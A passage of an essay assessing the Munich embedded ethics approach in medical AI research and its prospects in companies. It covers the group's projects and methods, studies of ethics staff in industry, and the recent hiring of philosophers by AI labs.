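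During these years the group renamed its approach Embedded Ethics and Social Science, to give social research equal weight with ethical analysis. McLennan and colleagues now bring their projects together in a Munich hub of the same name. The work on the recorder fits the new name better than the old one, since lawyers changed the question, engineers proposed the device and social scientists worked out who should be able to read it. This is encouraging for mixed teams but gives less support to the original argument that developers need a trained ethicist.

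### Seven projects and nine methods

Willem and colleagues count seven projects since 2019, all of them in health. Apart from the care robots, they dealt with:

- AI for diagnosis in dermatology and radiology (DR-AI);
- genetic risk scores (INTERVENE);
- brain technology for mental illness and pain (NEUROTECH);
- biological markers for eczema and psoriasis (BIOMAP);
- fairness and trust in medical imaging (MedAIcine);
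- an algorithm that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals (METHAD).

METHAD is unusual among the listed projects because its purpose was to put moral principles into a machine. An ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers developed it. As an example of their care over its variables, Willem and colleagues say that it should consider a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. That is clearly right, but the doctor would probably have insisted on it too.

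From these projects they drew a toolbox of nine methods:

| Method | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Collect known issues and arguments | Reviews published in dermatology journals |
| Stakeholder analysis | Map who is involved, affected or interested | Early overviews of conflicting interests |
| Ethnography | Observe how researchers work and decide | Exit plans for brain-implant trials |
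| Peer-to-peer interviews | Bring out colleagues' unstated values | Interviews with the robotics engineers |
| Focus groups | Hear outsiders discuss concrete scenarios | Nursing students on care robots |
| Interviews with affected groups and outside experts | Learn what the literature misses | Patient representatives on biomarkers |
| Bias analysis | Look for unfairness in data and models | Chest X-ray tests |
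| Workshops | Work through findings with the team | Lego session, model card |
| Joint publication | Reach technical readers | Data recorder paper |

Most of these are ordinary methods of social research. Willem and colleagues do not claim them as their own, but they consider it distinctive to use them to give practical ethical guidance in every phase of a project.

### X-rays, skin lesions and brain implants

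The chest X-ray study is the easiest of the results for outsiders to check. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) examined two models that learn what normal scans look like and flag whatever deviates. Using three large public datasets, they varied each patient group's share of the training data. A model's performance for a group changed linearly with that group's share.

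Differences between the groups remained even when the model was trained on equal numbers from each. According to Willem and colleagues, the gap between men and women was also wider among old patients than among young ones, which left older women at a particular disadvantage. A developer who checked sex and age separately could have missed how poorly the model performed for them.

Researchers can compare a model's performance by sex and age without an embedded ethicist, and they had already done a good deal of this work on other kinds of medical AI. An ethicist would have more to contribute afterwards. For example, if a hospital's model helps most patients but works worst for older women, and balancing the data will not fix it, someone has to decide whether to use the model and for whom.

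In the dermatology project, the embedded researcher Theresa Willem co-authored the technical paper, *Transformer-based interpretable multi-modal data fusion for skin lesion classification* (Cheslerean-Boghiu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023). It presents a model that combines a picture of a skin lesion with information about the patient. The project held workshops structured around model cards, short standard documents that state what a model is for, where it should not be used and what may affect its results. The paper's section on limitations draws on these discussions, and its appendix contains a model card.

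The two datasets behind the model show why a model card is useful. One has 21 pieces of information per patient, including skin type, but only about 1,500 usable records. The other has about 25,000 images but gives only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, so no one can use its patient information to check whether the model works equally well on dark and light skin. A model card can warn the next developer about this kind of gap, but it does not change the model and helps only those who read it.

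In NEUROTECH, the brain-implant project, embedded researchers studied the relationship between neuroscientists and their patients and found gaps in how people understood the end of a trial. A volunteer may still have an implant when the study closes, and somebody then has to maintain or remove it. The researchers concluded that trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them. If trials adopt this recommendation, it will be the most valuable result of the three projects, because patients can't simply hand the device back. Willem and colleagues don't report any trial changing its plans as a result.

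### The missing comparison

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Willem and colleagues present nine methods that proved useful but none that they tried and dropped, although a list of failures would have helped other projects at least as much. Breuer and colleagues are more open about their difficulties. Neither paper compares a team with embedded researchers to a similar team without them, so readers cannot tell which changes would have happened anyway.

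A proper comparison would be hard to arrange, since no two humanoid robot programmes are much alike. An easier check would have been for the engineers to write down before each workshop what they intended to build next, and for an outsider to compare those notes later with what they built. Even the STIR studies, despite their weaknesses, differed enough in method for a reader to compare them.

In an informal comparison, Breuer and colleagues saw the strongest effects in the roboticists who belonged to the pilot team and had training in focus groups. They call this "tentative evidence" that learning another discipline's methods makes researchers more attentive to other people's concerns. They are right to be cautious, because there were only two such roboticists, and engineers who agree to spend years working with ethicists are probably more receptive than their colleagues to begin with.

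Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Embedded Ethics and the “Soft Impacts” of Technology* that the approach may benefit developers as well as users, but say that confirming this with much confidence would take substantial long-term studies. They still think the "mere prospect" of greater ethical sensitivity can encourage wider adoption. That prospect is a good reason to run the studies, but a weaker reason for other universities to pay for the programme before the studies are done.

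In *From an ethics ‘side dish’ to ‘your modus operandi’*, an American study, Tubig, Brown and colleagues interviewed researchers at a neural engineering centre about what difference ten years of work with ethicists had made. Interviewees may be polite about their collaborators, especially when those collaborators conduct the interviews, but engineers can still say which advice they ignored. The Munich reports would be more convincing if they included similar interviews with host researchers who never joined the pilot team.

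### Time, money and careers

Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole length of a project. They acknowledge that many projects can't afford this, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, and call it a significant limitation. They advise poorer projects to embed someone for selected phases and to study fewer topics. The pilot had several researchers from four fields for more than four years, so it provides little evidence of how well that would work and doesn't even show what a single full-time ethicist would have achieved.

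The group's practical advice also takes time to follow. In *Toward best practices in embedded ethics*, Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2023) drew suggestions from the pilot. The main ones, as listed in the toolbox paper, are to agree early on what key terms mean, fit discussions around the engineers' schedules, use concrete examples, protect trade secrets and give everyone a chance to take part. Willem and colleagues add that technical colleagues often hoped the embedded researcher would take over the work of an external ethics board, and advise settling the researcher's tasks at the start so that such requests don't crowd out her research.

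The doctoral researchers collaborated on top of writing a normal thesis. Breuer and colleagues write that joint work became harder to take on as their doctorates advanced, because they had to show expertise in their own disciplines and universities did not always recognise or reward other work. This is a serious problem for an approach that depends on long-lasting trust, because a junior researcher who has spent three years getting to know the engineers has good reason to withdraw just when she is becoming most useful to them.

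### Use in other projects

Some of the approach's spread since then comes from the Munich group itself. STAGE, a European study of healthy ageing with 22 partners in 11 countries, uses the approach, and according to TUM's *STAGE* project page, the Munich ethicists are responsible for that part of the study. The ethics team identified ageism as a problem in the field and helped create an interactive art installation to get the researchers to think about it.

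Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) examine 4D PICTURE, a European project on decision tools for cancer patients, in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*. Their team includes two members of the Munich institute alongside ethicists from Amsterdam and Rotterdam. They had noticed that literature surveys on the ethics of such tools tend to produce the same general issues, so they went through the project part by part, discussed the literature with the researchers doing the work, and identified 13 challenges.

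Some of the issues are familiar, such as biased data, while others are more specific to the project. For example, a model may have so little evidence about a small group of patients that its prediction would confuse more than help, and a doctor must then decide whether she may withhold it from the patient. The list also includes the embedded ethicist's own position. It is a better agenda than another set of principles, but it is still only an agenda, which Bak and colleagues present as a basis for further research.

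More independent support comes from a synthetic biology consortium called POSSIBL, whose members describe an experience similar to Lunshof's. *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* (2026) reports that the consortium set out to include ethics from the start, which the Munich pilot could not do, and found it difficult. The paper concludes that occasional check-ins are not enough and that scientists must treat ethicists as collaborators rather than consultants.

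In the focus group study *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), developers and researchers themselves suggested having bioethicists on research teams. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), an interview study of AI in radiology and cancer care, recommends embedded ethics throughout a system's life. Both studies are evidence of demand for embedded ethics, but neither tested whether it works.

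Some people think the ethicist doesn't have to stay with a project throughout. Willem, Spindler and colleagues (2026) convened a conference panel in Kraków in September 2026, partly to plan a network for people doing this kind of work. One contributor proposed targeted ethics sessions to help developers reframe a design problem, without an ethicist permanently on the team. Another described "ethics residencies" of seven to nine weeks in protein research laboratories, which are shorter than a STIR placement. If such visits achieve most of what a permanent post does, they would suit projects that can't afford one.

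It is hard to say how widely researchers have taken up the Munich approach in particular. Gießler, Hirsbrunner and colleagues, in *Interdisciplinarity for reflexive modernization*, call embedded ethics prominent but poorly defined, and note that people use the term interchangeably with ELSI, RRI and technology assessment. A project can therefore describe its ethics as embedded whether the ethicist attends every development meeting or writes a separate report at the end.

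## Whether the proposal can work in companies

McLennan and colleagues thought that universities and public-private partnerships could adopt their approach most easily, but they also considered it suitable for firms that develop medical AI. A company that calls its ethics embedded but does little about it can use the term in its advertising, whereas a research consortium that does so wastes some grant money. The Munich group's own reported projects have all been in research, so most of the evidence about companies comes from related work done under other names.

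### An ethicist can lose her job

Commercial developers work under pressure for speed and profit, and McLennan and colleagues accept that a company may ignore ethical advice that would cost it money. They cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of extreme differences in power. Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she and her managers fell out over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti also calls it a firing in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025).

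Gebru ran a research team and published under her own name. The ethicist in the Munich proposal would probably be easier to remove. She would have no team of her own, and outsiders might never hear of her dispute because it would concern an unreleased design she had promised to keep confidential. The Munich guidance asks teams to settle at the start who decides what, but this doesn't bind an employer who can rearrange the team or end the ethicist's contract.

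Ratti thinks ethicists who help design AI systems inside companies may need to understand corporate management, because they have to persuade colleagues to accept constraints. The Munich guidance on expertise doesn't mention this skill. An ethicist would also need some protection when persuasion fails. A company could let her report to its board instead of the project's head, or give her a contractual right to publish a dissent after a delay, but neither is among the nine points.

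### Ethics washing and enforcement

In the Technical University of Munich's 2020 interview, Alena Buyx said one couldn't be certain of preventing embedded ethics from turning into ethics washing. She said the key was mutual openness and a readiness to act on the ethical points, and she thought her university was ideally placed because Sami Haddadin had supported the idea from the beginning. But this describes a host that already wants the ethicist's advice. A company that wants an ethicist only for show would not be open in this way, which supports Buyx's further point that laws will be needed.

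McLennan and colleagues expect that some enforcement will at times be necessary, whether through regulation, certification or voluntary measures. They suggest borrowing "ethics seals" and compliance programmes from other industries. They also insist that ethics must not become a new form of industry self-regulation, which is hard to reconcile with their inclusion of voluntary measures.

The value of a seal would depend on what a company had to do to get one. If the company only had to employ an ethicist, the seal would make ethics washing more convincing. A better scheme might require the company to record each of the ethicist's objections and the team's response, and to show the record to an outside auditor. The auditor could review it without publishing trade secrets, which would ease the conflict between openness and confidentiality that McLennan and colleagues left to each project.

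Legal enforcement can go wrong in a similar way. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) cite the EU's data protection law as a warning. It lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but barely defines the term, so companies' own lawyers and compliance staff have a good deal of freedom to decide what it covers. A law that told developers to "consider ethical issues" would leave them just as free to decide what that requires.

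### Who pays

McLennan and colleagues leave open who would pay embedded ethicists. For academic pilots they imagine public money, which kept the Responsible Robotics researchers financially independent of their host. They expect some companies to resist at first, but they are optimistic because large technology companies were already hiring ethicists and scandals over AI had given companies a financial reason to prevent harm.

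The argument from scandals is only partly convincing. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ethics staff, some of whom gained influence during a crisis. But others, who worked on generative AI at different companies, said that colleagues had known about some of the problems that later made the news and had not prioritized fixing them. In those cases, the prospect of bad publicity was evidently not enough to make fixing the problems a priority. It may have been enough in other cases, which nobody outside the company would have heard about.

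Dependence on an employer's budget also makes the work precarious. Several interviewees lost their jobs before the study began or after they took part, and one said that a team's work could be "wiped out overnight". One company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer took on some of the work. Ethicists are easy to cut in a bad year because a company's accounts include their salaries but not the harm they prevent.

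### What people in industry report

In June 2022, members of the Munich group took a stand at automatica, an automation trade fair in Munich, and asked 22 company representatives whether anybody in their company worked on ethics. Only a few said no or didn't know. The others mostly connected ethics with one of four things:

- a department, such as public relations, human resources or compliance;
- the company's culture and its standards of professional conduct;
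- the demands of business partners, for example that no supplier use child labour;
- features of a product, such as a door-entry system that processes biometric data locally.

A company could give any of these answers without having an ethicist who talks to its developers. The representatives also made few connections to the debate over the EU's planned AI law. However, they were mostly sales and marketing staff, who may not know what their engineers do, and the researchers had said they worked on ethics, which invites a positive answer. The conversations were informal and the sample was not representative. Still, the conversations suggest that ethics was not yet a selling point in this industry, since salespeople would have been the first to mention it.

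Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 US professionals from eight technology companies, five of which sold mainly to businesses and three of which ran social media. Most were engineers or product managers who worked on AI ethics, and 21 were full-time employees. The participants typically belonged to ethics teams that dealt with many products, so their experience differs from that of an ethicist embedded in one development team.

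Ethics staff depended heavily on personal relationships for access to product teams. No rule required teams to cooperate, so those that did often had members with a personal interest in ethics and time to spare. One company experimented with longer placements in product teams, the closest thing in the study to the Munich approach, but the ethics staff joined at different stages and saw different amounts of the work. One participant, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines, was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The same participant said that the only way to audit a product effectively was to write scripts that scraped data from it.

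Although the ethics staff had access, they had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. On one generative AI product, they wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team refused to give up a feature it was keen to sell. It made a real concession by accepting more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, but it decided which concession to make.

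Three kinds of argument helped the ethics staff get changes made:

| Argument | Why it worked | What it tended to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires it | One lawyer's objection could override executives | Issues without legal risk, such as users' control over a system |
| It improves the product | The product team already wanted this | Harms to small groups of users |
| There is a public crisis | Managers wanted a quick repair | Problems that had not yet attracted attention |

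One product manager saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road" when there was no legal risk and making the product fairer would significantly harm it. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's habit of releasing the simplest version of a product that works.

Ethics staff had a stronger position in companies that required an ethics review before release. Some companies had started with optional reviews and later made them compulsory, with support from senior managers. This complicates the Munich argument that late review is a weakness of existing ethics committees. But a company could combine compulsory review with an ethicist in the team. She would learn about problems early, and the review would give the team a reason to listen to her.

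Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) give a broader but less detailed picture in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. In August and September 2024, they surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, developers, testers, security staff, researchers and ethicists. Product managers and requirements analysts were generally more familiar with ethical principles and often led risk assessments. Testers and security staff were less familiar with the principles, except for data protection and privacy. Europeans knew less than North Americans about most principles and government initiatives, but not about data protection, privacy or the EU AI Act. This suggests that legal requirements influence which ethical principles people learn.

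These differences suggest that an embedded ethicist should spend time with the testers as well as the lead developer. But the respondents came from online forums and a paid survey platform that could filter them by industry but not by job, and nearly half were in North America. They also reported their own knowledge and practices, and a developer who knows every principle on the list may still lack the power to delay a launch.

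Interviews are better evidence about power, since an ethicist knows whether a team invited her and whether it rejected her advice. Twenty-six interviews can show that such problems occur at several companies, but not how common they are. The study also recruited people who worked on ethics, so it has only their side of disputes with product teams. However, its main finding, that ethics teams lacked resources and authority, also appeared in an earlier study, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023).

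Neither method can show that products improved. Many interviewees knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, and even when a product changed, it was hard to tell what harm the change had prevented. Finding out would require measuring outcomes for users, for instance whether a diagnostic model made fewer errors for older women after an ethicist intervened than a similar model developed without an ethicist.

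### Closeness and distance

Bleher and Braun ask who is responsible for embedding ethics. Courses for engineers make the engineers responsible, while the Munich group gives ethicists responsibility for the ethical reflection. In a company, much of the responsibility surely belongs to senior management, which hires the ethicist, sets the deadlines and decides whether anyone must respond to her.

They also warn that an approach so closely tied to its context risks being biased by it. An ethicist who spends every day with developers may come to see the trade-offs as they do. In a possible example, many participants in interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues saw their role as providing information and thought that product teams should make the final decision. One was frustrated by teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought that product managers should decide. This may be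 a sound judgement, since product managers know more about costs and customers, but it is also a comfortable belief for someone who has no power to decide.

The best argument for ethicists who keep a professional distance is that someone whose salary and friendships don't depend on the project can more easily say that the company should abandon it. An outside ethicist can't replace one who works on the team, but can check whether that ethicist has become too accommodating.

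In 2025, Tigard argued that ethicists should work closely with developers and users, often for months. He says companies that take up ethics often settle for outside consultants, lofty principles or a review of the finished product, so everyone else can treat ethics as somebody else's job. He also says working closely with ethicists will give companies a "competitive business advantage", because products that fit people's values are more likely to be widely adopted and less likely to need a redesign or provoke a backlash.

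The argument that ethics helps sales will appeal to managers who have to justify a budget, and it will often be true. But it repeats the product-quality argument, and it gives a company no reason to choose the more ethical design when that design sells worse. It also fits badly with the 2022 paper, co-written by Tigard, which separates ethics from marketing. The two positions are compatible if higher sales are treated as a welcome side effect. Even so, an ethicist hired to increase sales will find it hard to recommend withdrawing a product.

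### Philosophers at AI companies in 2026

Bleher and Braun observed in 2023 that large technology companies were increasingly placing ethics experts in their engineering teams, but that nobody had yet called this embedded ethics. The leading AI developers have since hired more philosophers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026). The New York Times counted at least six each at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Ukrainian summary (InternetUA, *Від безробітних до затребуваних*, 2026). Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, lists four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind (*Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*).

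The journalist Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the trend for The Economist, explained it in NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026). Companies want models that reason better, he said, and above all models that are safer. The philosophers' work varies a good deal:

- **Writing principles for models.** Amanda Askell is the primary author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, according to the University of Dundee, where she studied. It is addressed to the model and explains the reasons for its principles.
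- **Working with engineers.** Philosophers at Google DeepMind run "moral imagination" workshops for engineering teams, and also study questions such as the ethics of self-driving vehicles, as InternetUA relates.
- **Research on machine consciousness.** Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have hired experts in psychology, ethics and philosophy as they expand this research, according to the Financial Times' *Top AI labs expand research into machine ‘consciousness’*.

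The workshops most resemble what the Munich group does, although they don't give an ethicist a permanent place in the team. Askell's role goes further than the Munich proposal in that she helps decide how the model should behave, rather than advising the people who do. But writing principles for a machine is close to the other meaning of "embedded ethics" that McLennan and colleagues distinguished from their own, and it doesn't put an ethicist beside the engineers who build a particular hospital tool.

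When the NPR host asked whether these philosophers were central to decision-making, Sutherland said he thought they held "pretty senior positions" and pointed to the constitutions and Google's AI Principles. That is considerable influence over what a model should do, but it is unclear from his answer whether any of them can delay a release or turn away a customer. The ethics staff in the interview study lacked that kind of power.

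*Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, in The Week, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when designing rules for ChatGPT. That figure makes more sense if most of them were consulted briefly, which McLennan and colleagues would not count as embedding.

The same article mentions critics who accuse the industry of ethics washing. The philosopher Alice Crary made a related charge in an April 2026 talk (Crary 2026, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*). A company's philosopher can do useful work on a model and improve the company's image at the same time. A record of times her advice cost the company money would be more informative than her job title.

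Elsewhere in the technology industry, ethicists seem to be losing ground. Donig, in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, reports that ethics roles, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of "Responsible Tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew rapidly. The number of ethics jobs could have held steady if the total number of "Responsible Tech" jobs had grown about sevenfold, but Donig describes a field that has "largely evaporated". A dozen philosophers at two AI laboratories would hardly change these figures, and most companies that make medical AI have far less money to spend on philosophers.
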